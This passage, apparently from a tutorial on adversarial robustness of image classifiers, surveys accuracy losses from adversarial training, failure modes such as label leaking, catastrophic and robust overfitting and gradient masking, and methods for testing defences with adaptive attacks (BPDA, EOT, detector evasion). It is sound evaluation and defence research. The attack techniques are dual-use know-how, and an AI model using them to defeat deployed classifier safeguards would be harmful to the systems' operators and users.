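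Bunzel took each robust model's clean accuracy and subtracted that of an ordinary reference model, so a negative gap means lost accuracy. One reference was the best ordinary model on the same dataset. Another was an ordinary model with the same architecture, which comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used that of a related architecture.

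| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Mean gap, same or related architecture | Mean gap, exact architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
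| ImageNet, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap depends heavily on the task. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, and its gap with exactly matched architectures is almost twice as large. The CIFAR-10 gap with exactly matched architectures agrees with the one in Mądry and colleagues' controlled comparison.

These averages mix old and new models, so the best models are a better guide for a developer choosing one. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in the comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the most robust model has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under attack, while the best ordinary model has 91.0% clean accuracy.

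The matched gaps probably understate how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training itself. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the $L_\infty$ group used extra training data, while the ordinary references with the same architecture mostly come from the original papers. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose the originally published versions of the reference models over later ones with improved training. Some of the related architectures used as references are also much smaller than the networks they replace. Two robust models beat their matched reference. One did so by 0.4 points on ImageNet, where every match is exact, and the reference's older training method may explain this.

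### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, cited by Bunzel, argues that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is inherent rather than a sign of poor training. The argument applies only to data in which the most accurate predictions rely on many weak clues that an attacker can reverse.

In a small example of such data, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of 100 weak features equals $0.3y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one weak feature predicts $y$ poorly, but averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, so the sign of the average equals $y$ 99.9% of the time.

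An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift each weak feature by $-0.6y$, which changes its mean from $0.3y$ to $-0.3y$. A classifier that averages the weak features is then right only 0.1% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. To do better than 95% on clean data, it has to side with the weak features when they contradict the strong one. On clean data such a contradiction usually means that the strong feature is wrong, which happens in 5% of cases. Under attack, the same contradiction shows up in the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right, and the attacked features look exactly like clean features with the opposite label. Since 95 is 19 times 5, every classifier on this data satisfies

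$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq 19 \times \text{clean error}.$$

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, however large the network or the training set.

This conclusion depends on $\epsilon$, though. If the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack and 99.9% of the time without one. It is then more accurate than the strong feature in both cases, so there is no trade-off. The example proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but whether it is unavoidable for photographs at 8/255 depends on the properties of photographs.

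The decomposition behind TRADES supports the pessimistic view even less directly, because natural error and boundary error can both be zero. If images from different classes always lay more than $2\epsilon$ apart, a classifier could achieve this by giving every point within $\epsilon$ of an image that image's label. Zhang and colleagues' striped example forces a choice between the two errors only because the attacker can perturb an input enough to change its correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues' human study suggests that something similar happens for about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images, far fewer than the 26% on which their best network fails.

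Progress since 2017 is the best evidence that much of the loss was avoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network beats Mądry and colleagues' by about 6 percentage points on clean accuracy and 28 on robust accuracy, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. Better training could not have raised both numbers if the older network had been at the limit of an unavoidable trade-off. Bunzel's comparison also includes a hybrid model that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has the highest clean accuracy in its group, at 95.2%.

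Two recent papers look for the cause in how networks learn. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that adversarially trained networks fail to learn some useful features. In their model, each class has two features: 60% of its images show both, 20% show only the first, and 20% show only the second. An ordinary network that has learned the first feature always benefits from learning the second, because it can then classify the images that show only the second.

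In adversarial training, the second feature is easy to attack at first, and it gives the attacker another way to cause errors on images that show both features. With the values Zhou and Pei choose, learning the second feature raises the average adversarial error from about 0.58 to 0.73. Training therefore does not push the network to learn it, although the network might have become robust on it later. They propose using an ordinarily trained network to guide adversarial training past this obstacle. Their values are illustrative, so the calculation shows only that the obstacle can exist.

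In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images near the decision boundary, defined as those that an attack one-tenth of the usual size can push across it. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly changed the network's final robustness, and at the right strength it improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is therefore apparently unnecessary for robustness.

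Their training method uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary and adds a penalty that encourages predictions to change smoothly between two attacked versions of the same image. Compared with ordinary PGD training, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. Bunzel's reference clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 is 93.0%, so the method recovered less than a tenth of the lost clean accuracy.

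## How adversarial training fails and how to notice

Adversarial training can fail even when the accuracy measured during training is high. The training loop measures accuracy on the training images, under one attack and with one perturbation set. A network can score well on this measure and still not be robust when the images, the attack or the kind of perturbation changes.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM images and tested it with FGSM, it classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones at $\epsilon = 8/255$. The attack turned wrong answers into right ones on at least 12% of the test images.

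Their explanation is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and a single step is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from the pattern of changes. They call this *label leaking*. By their definition, a label leaks if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack doesn't. They also found label leaking in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, where the labels of 79 of 10,000 test digits leaked at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than it corrected.

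*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with attacks that never used the true label, so leaked information can't be the whole explanation. Its measurements suggest that another cause is a correlation between input gradients that turns slightly negative for some small values of $\epsilon$, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it.

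A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker chooses a change $d$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is $1 + d^3 - 0.1d$. At $d = 0$ the loss is 1.0 and the slope is $-0.1$, so FGSM moves to $d = -1$, where the loss is only 0.1. The highest loss, 1.9, is at $d = 1$. FGSM goes the wrong way because the slope at $d = 0$, though correct, describes the loss only very near that point.

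The simplest symptom is higher accuracy under attack than on clean inputs, known as label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues found that it disappeared when they used a multi-step attack or a one-step attack that didn't need the true label. For testing, they recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. This works poorly in training. After 90,000 updates, a network trained that way had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at $\epsilon = 8/255$, barely above the 37.9% of an ordinary network. Training on steps towards the least likely label gave 76.2%. This method prevents label leaking, but the resulting networks still fail against multi-step attacks.

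### Catastrophic overfitting

In *catastrophic overfitting*, a network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero during one-step training, while its accuracy under FGSM stays high. Wong and colleagues, who named it, saw reasonably robust networks lose their robustness within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Clean accuracy can't be used to detect the failure, since it stayed above 85% in their failed CIFAR-10 runs.

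PGD accuracy collapses on the training images too, which makes the check cheap. At the end of each epoch, the developer runs 5-step PGD on a single training batch. If accuracy has suddenly dropped, the developer stops and goes back to an earlier copy of the network. This rescued two of Wong and colleagues' failed runs:

| One-step training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
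| Start at the original image, full run | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step 16/255, full run | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 70.9% | 40.4% |

The rescued networks have about 15 percentage points less clean accuracy, probably because training stopped while the learning rate was still high.

#### Why it happens

Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM produces too narrow a range of changes. When it starts from the original image, it moves almost every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on changes between zero and $\epsilon$. When they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the changes it found did tend to lie in that range.

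*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this idea by removing the variety from PGD training. The modified training reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training without early stopping, so variety doesn't seem to be essential. The paper's explanation is that a random start makes the final change smaller on average, and FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances.

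For $\epsilon = 8/255$, with a random start and a step of 8/255, the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel is $0.82\epsilon$. A step of 10/255 raises this to $0.89\epsilon$. A step of 16/255 carries every pixel to the edge of the permitted range wherever it started, so the change is always exactly $\epsilon$. This fits Wong and colleagues' results, in which 10/255 worked and 16/255 failed.

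The size of the changes can't be the full explanation either. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes N-FGSM, a method that prevents the collapse by using larger changes and skipping the step that projects them back into the permitted set.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes a feedback loop. Some attacked training images are abnormal in that they fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. With random-start FGSM at $\epsilon = 16/255$, the network's robustness collapsed in the ninth epoch. Lin reports that suppressing the abnormal examples can prevent the collapse, which supports the idea that they help cause it.

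#### What prevents it

A random start often only delays the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it did so on CIFAR-10 from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Wong and colleagues trained for 30 epochs or fewer in their main CIFAR-10 experiments with one-step training, so their short schedule may have helped prevent the collapse.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts work because they let the network recover after it begins to collapse. To test this, the researchers removed the random start and ran PGD for a few batches whenever overfitting appeared. The network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas training with random starts alone overfitted after around 15,000 batches. Running a few batches of PGD when the end-of-epoch check fails therefore takes little compute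 and avoids abandoning the run.

Other remedies change the training more permanently. GradAlign, described in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, trains the model to have similar gradients at the unaltered and attacked images. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs.

Developers should also repeat one-step training with different random seeds. Wong and colleagues tested on MNIST an older method that used a more restricted random start. Over ten seeds, its robust accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs looked successful and others failed completely. Their own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

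### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain why one-step training is so prone to these failures. A developer who trains on FGSM replaces the true worst loss with the loss at the point that FGSM finds, $x_{\text{FGSM}}$. A network can make that loss small by being robust, but it can also do so when

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

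Adversarial training can fail when the attack finds a harmless input although a harmful one exists nearby. The network's parameters determine both its answers and the gradients that guide the attack, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer didn't intend.

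They looked for this in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. Against an ordinary network, a one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, but against the adversarially trained network it reached only 7%. The adversarially trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10). These gradients were substantial but pointed in directions that didn't help the attacker, whereas defensive distillation had masked gradients by making them vanish.

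The table shows the accuracy of both networks on ImageNet at $\epsilon = 16/256$.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Random half-size step, then a half-size gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

The trained network was more vulnerable to changes computed on a different network than to changes computed on itself. Adding a random step before the gradient step also cut its accuracy from 73.4% to 35.2%. This did more damage than two gradient steps, so a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image.

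The loss $1 + d^3 - 0.1d$ behaves similarly. If the attacker first moves to $d = 0.5$ or $d = -0.5$ at random, the slope is positive at both points. A half-size gradient step then ends at $d = 1$, where the loss is 1.9, or at $d = 0$, where it is 1.0. Plain FGSM reaches a loss of 0.1.

Training on the randomised attack doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Tramèr and colleagues did this on MNIST, the network was over 90% accurate under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

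*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes watching for gradient masking during training by comparing the average loss on PGD and FGSM images. In one-step training, the two losses are similar early on, and a large gap opens once the network starts to mask its gradients. In PGD training, the gap is small at both the start and the end.

#### Ensemble adversarial training

Training a network can't weaken an attack computed on a different one, so Tramèr and colleagues generated some of the attacked images using other networks, trained beforehand and then left unchanged. In each batch they replaced half of the images with attacked versions, picking at random whether to compute the changes on the current network or on one of the fixed ones. This can take less computation than ordinary adversarial training because the developer can compute the fixed networks' gradients once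 and store them.

They tested the resulting networks with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of 20 such attacks, including multi-step ones.

| Source of the attacked training images | Clean accuracy | White-box one-step attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| The network itself | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
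| Itself and two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

Ensemble training improved resistance to transfer attacks by about 7 percentage points over ordinary one-step training but lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped, so the benefit seems to come mainly from using any outside attacks. The method also reduced masking, with the one-step attack reaching 13% to 18% of the multi-step loss, up from 7%.

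A larger ensemble-trained network scored 95.3% and came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences. The attackers submitted methods for generating adversarial examples that could not query the defences.

Ensemble training doesn't protect against an attacker who can see the parameters. Ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to those of the ordinary one-step network under white-box multi-step attacks and under the attack with a random first step. Tramèr and colleagues didn't test attackers who query the model, but they acknowledge that such an attacker could estimate the gradients and use the randomised attack. Their theoretical guarantee covers a future transfer attack only if that attack isn't much stronger, on average, than the attacks used in training. Ensemble training is therefore reasonable when the parameters stay secret and queries are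 limited, but a developer who expects white-box attacks needs to train against a stronger attack.

### Robust overfitting

A stronger training attack makes masking less likely, but the network can still overfit to its training images. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving as training continues, so developers tend to train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that training this long does considerable harm in adversarial training.

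"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, cutting the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the adversarial loss on the training images was still falling. The paper calls this *robust overfitting* and found it on every dataset it tested.

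| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), $L_\infty$ | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training published robust networks. The networks lost much of their robustness, which shows that their original training had stopped at a good point.

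Catastrophic and robust overfitting need different checks. Catastrophic overfitting is sudden and appears on the training images. Robust overfitting is gradual, and the network keeps improving on attacked training images while it gets worse on new ones. Running PGD on a training batch would therefore miss it, so the developer has to attack images that the network hasn't trained on.

#### Stopping early

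The remedy is early stopping based on attacked validation images:

1. Set aside some labelled training images and never train on them.
2. Attack them with PGD after each epoch and record the network's accuracy.
3. Save a copy of the network whenever this accuracy reaches a new high.
4. Use the best saved copy, however long training continued.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues were already using the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to choose the best checkpoint of a ResNet-18, which had 53.1% robust accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint that did best on the test set gave 53.3%, so 1,000 images were enough. Choosing on the test set would also have made the reported accuracy slightly too high.

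They compared this with other common ways to reduce overfitting, with each method's settings tuned:

| Method | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| $L_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $L_2$ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (hiding a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
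| Extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The extra images were the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping, and they did so only when combined with it. Robust accuracy with the extra images varied so much between epochs that the network from the final epoch was, on average, no better than one trained without them and stopped early.

The choice of stopping point also affects comparisons between training methods, and it accounted for most of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, almost 10 percentage points more than Mądry and colleagues' network. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and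 tested with the same attack, reached 57.7%.

#### An unexplained effect

The cause of robust overfitting is still uncertain. Smoother learning-rate schedules produced the same decline and a lower peak, so the abrupt cut in the learning rate isn't the only cause. Excess network size doesn't fully explain it either. Wider networks were more robust at their best point, but networks of every width lost robustness with further training. Rice and colleagues conclude that neither classical statistics nor modern accounts of deep learning fully explain the problem. Robey and colleagues blamed the cross-entropy attack (see the section on training). Lin proposes that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all involve networks memorising particular training patterns too strongly. The three could share this tendency and still differ in speed and symptoms, so each still needs its own check.

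### Changes that training did not cover

A network can withstand a strong attack on new images and still fail when the attacker makes a different kind of change. This can happen on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black (0) or white (1). If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel stays at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 removes the attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this rounding makes MNIST networks about as robust as adversarial training does.

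The first-layer filters in the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues threshold the input, so they stop helping once a change is large enough to cross the threshold. This probably explains why the network's accuracy drops sharply when $\epsilon$ slightly exceeds the 0.3 used in training.

Rounding can even help an attacker who works under a different limit. With an $L_2$ limit of 1.5, an attacker can turn only two pixels from black to white. If the network rounds its input, changing a pixel by 0.51 has the same effect as changing it by 1, so the attacker can flip eight pixels within the same limit ($0.51 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 1.44$). Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, report that defences built for one type of change sometimes make networks more vulnerable to another. They also prove that, in a simple statistical setting,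 some trade-off between robustness to different types of change is unavoidable.

#### Training on several kinds of change

An obvious response is to run one attack for each kind of change and train on whichever result has the highest loss. For two permitted sets $\mathcal{S}_1$ and $\mathcal{S}_2$, the inner problem becomes

$$\max\Big\{ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_1} L(\theta, x + \delta, y), \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}_2} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big\}.$$

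Training against several sets of perturbations at once requires an attack for each set, and the results are disappointing. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against $L_\infty$, $L_2$ and $L_1$ attacks together (the $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels). Robust accuracy was only about 50%, well below the accuracy from training on each attack separately. They attribute part of the shortfall to gradient masking, so gradient masking can return even when training uses multi-step attacks.

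The formula also leaves out mixtures, such as half of an $L_\infty$ change combined with half of an $L_2$ change. With limits of 0.3 and 1.5, an attacker could shift every pixel by 0.15 and two of them by a further 0.5. The result lies outside both permitted sets, although each change uses no more than half of its limit. Tramèr and Boneh built attacks of this kind, which lowered the networks' accuracy further.

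Real attackers may also use changes that don't fit any of these norms. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a set of ImageNet tests from attacks not used in training, including four new ones. Existing defences provided little robustness to these attacks. A developer whose threat model includes other changes therefore can't rely on an $L_\infty$ result and needs to test each type of change separately.

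### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under a one-step attack is higher than clean accuracy | Label leaking | Repeat the test with PGD, or with a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label |
| PGD accuracy on training images suddenly drops to near zero while FGSM accuracy stays high | Catastrophic overfitting | Run 5-step PGD on one training batch after every epoch |
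| Transferred changes work better than white-box ones, or a random first step greatly strengthens the attack | Gradient masking | Compare the loss under FGSM with the loss under PGD from several random starts |
| PGD accuracy rises on training images but falls on new ones | Robust overfitting | Attack a validation set after every epoch and compare saved copies |
| Accuracy collapses just above the training $\epsilon$ or under another norm | Training covered too narrow a set of changes | Test a range of $\epsilon$, other norms and changes that fit no norm |
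| The network gives every image the same label | The network is too small for the task | Try a larger network or a smaller $\epsilon$ |

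## Testing a trained model with attacks

A failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, since one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*). For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% under FGSM but 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, so its robust accuracy on those digits is at most 89.3%.

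The bound holds for the tested images, so applying it to other images adds sampling error. If a model classifies about half of 1,000 attacked images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. With 10,000 images, it is 0.5 points.

A developer who wants a tight bound can work in this order:

1. State exactly what the model should withstand.
2. Run a standard set of strong attacks.
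3. Write a new attack for this particular defence.
4. Check that the attacks behave as working attacks should.
5. Report clean and robust accuracy together, with the attack settings.

### Stating the claim

As an example of a testable claim, Athalye and colleagues give 90% accuracy under $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. They say an attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. They also reject artificial limits on computation, such as capping an attack below several thousand steps. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another but succeeds equally often, the two models are equally robust.

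A defence's claimed accuracy under attack also has to be possible. One defence that compresses images before classifying them had a claimed accuracy of over 75% on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, doubted this before running any attack, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. Their attack fooled the defended model by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as for a network with no defence.

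Defenders should normally test against untargeted attacks, since a model that resits those also resists targeted ones. ImageNet is a partial exception. Athalye and colleagues used targeted attacks on it because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is hardly a meaningful failure. However, testing a defence only against targeted attacks gives weaker evidence that it is robust.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

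For the second step, most researchers now use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on the DLR loss, the rescaled margin.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), which looks for the smallest change that causes an error and succeeds if that change is within $\epsilon$.
- Square Attack, the random search described earlier.

AutoAttack doesn't require the user to choose a step size, so a bad choice can't accidentally weaken the test. The amount of computation still matters. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* ran AutoAttack with 100 iterations and 5 restarts.

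AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Athalye and colleagues had already recommended choosing the best attack separately for each image. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on six images, which leaves 40%. Reporting the accuracy under the single best attack would therefore overstate the model's robustness.

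RobustBench fixes the dataset, the perturbation limit and the attack, so its figures are comparable across papers. According to Bunzel, it records each model's clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, architecture, year and place of publication, and whether the developers used extra training data. Bunzel recommends that test reports also include the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model.

No fixed suite of attacks works well against every defence. AutoAttack works best on models that give the same answer every time and have useful gradients, and RobustBench restricts its main leaderboards to such models. Even for these, the listed robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value.

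### Writing an attack for the defence

An *adaptive attack* is an attack designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Athalye and colleagues compare it to the final evaluation on test data. If the developer changes the defence in response, the new version needs a new adaptive attack.

#### Getting a usable gradient

Many defences mask their gradients, deliberately or not. Athalye and colleagues group the causes into three kinds and offer a remedy for each.

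Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient. Suppose a developer protects the three-input logistic model from earlier sections by rounding each input to the nearest 0.1. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient through it is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. An attacker can get around this with *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), which keeps the rounding when computing the model's answer but replaces it with a smooth function when computing the gradient. Rounding barely changes its input, so the attacker can use the identity function, whose slope is 1, as the replacement.

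For the input $(0.5, 0.2, 0.4)$, this gives the same gradient as before, so a step of 0.3 again leads to $(0.2, 0.5, 0.1)$. Rounding leaves that point unchanged, so the model makes the same error as it did without the defence.

Other defences add randomness. A gradient from one random draw may be useless against the next draw, so the attacker averages over several. If $t$ is a random transformation of the input and $f$ is the function being optimised, the attacker uses

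$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

This method, *expectation over transformation* (EOT), defeated an ImageNet defence that randomly resized and padded each image. The defence's creators had tested an attack on a few fixed patterns and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten of ten trials.

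The third kind runs a long optimisation loop to clean up the input before classifying it. Gradients computed through that many steps can vanish or explode. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged. If $g$ is the clean-up, the attacker writes the image as $h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and searches over $z$.

#### Getting the right objective

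A good gradient doesn't help an attack that optimizes the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. They found that many evaluations used inconsistent losses.

One defence trained a separate detector for each class. It chose the class whose detector gave the highest score and rejected the input if even that score was low. In the original evaluation, the attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong detectors. Suppose the correct detector's score is 3 and the best wrong one is 1. Adding 5 to both scores raises the attack's objective from 1 to 6, but the defence still picks the correct class.

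Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and altered the input to make that class score higher than all the others. Once it did, they raised its score further so that the defence would accept the input. Repeating this for every wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary inputs.

Defences that try to detect adversarial examples often look for oddities in the outputs of standard attacks. PGD, for instance, tends to produce unusually confident errors, while attacks that minimise the change end up unusually close to the decision boundary. One detector added noise to each input and checked how the logits moved. It claimed to catch 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. To get past it, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a permitted $x'$ that minimised

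$$\| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the list of logits. The altered image then looked normal to any test based on the logits. The basic detector caught 17% of these attacks, and after the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

### Sanity checks

When an attack fails, evaluators need to find out why before they credit the defence. The checks for this come mostly from Athalye and colleagues, and later re-evaluations show what the checks can detect.

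**Accuracy should fall as the attack takes more steps, then level off.** One defence that combined several deliberately different networks had a reported accuracy of 48.4% at $\epsilon = 0.01$, based on attacks with 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, to 10% with 250, and to 7% with three repetitions. Finishing with a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves towards the original, reduced accuracy to 0%.

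**A large enough $\epsilon$ should defeat any model.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy must reach zero. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes kept almost 40% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$, where turning every image solid grey should leave a ten-class model with about 10%. The paper proposing the defence cited the decline in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy should have fallen much further. The defence's implementation applied several logarithms and exponentials in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable.

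**Black-box attacks should not succeed more often than white-box ones.** Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, had 80% accuracy under its creators' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. The Mądry MNIST network passes this check, since its accuracy stayed at or above 95.4% under the reported transfer attacks. But passing is weak evidence. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy.

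**Random search should not find errors that gradient attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points inside the permitted set. Against one defence built from generative models, a few thousand random tries pushed MNIST accuracy below 50%. That defence was so random that it misclassified unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could resubmit the same image until the defence failed.

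**Similar attacks should give similar results.** In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with a cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with a margin loss. The two rates usually differ by only a few percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that the attack used the raw gradient instead of its sign, which $L_\infty$ PGD normally uses. Because a confident model has tiny cross-entropy gradients, the attack hardly changed the image.

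A failed check points to a broken attack, but passing every check doesn't show that the model is robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues (2018) as a sufficient test. The signs don't cover every case of masked gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had said.

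### What re-evaluations found

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

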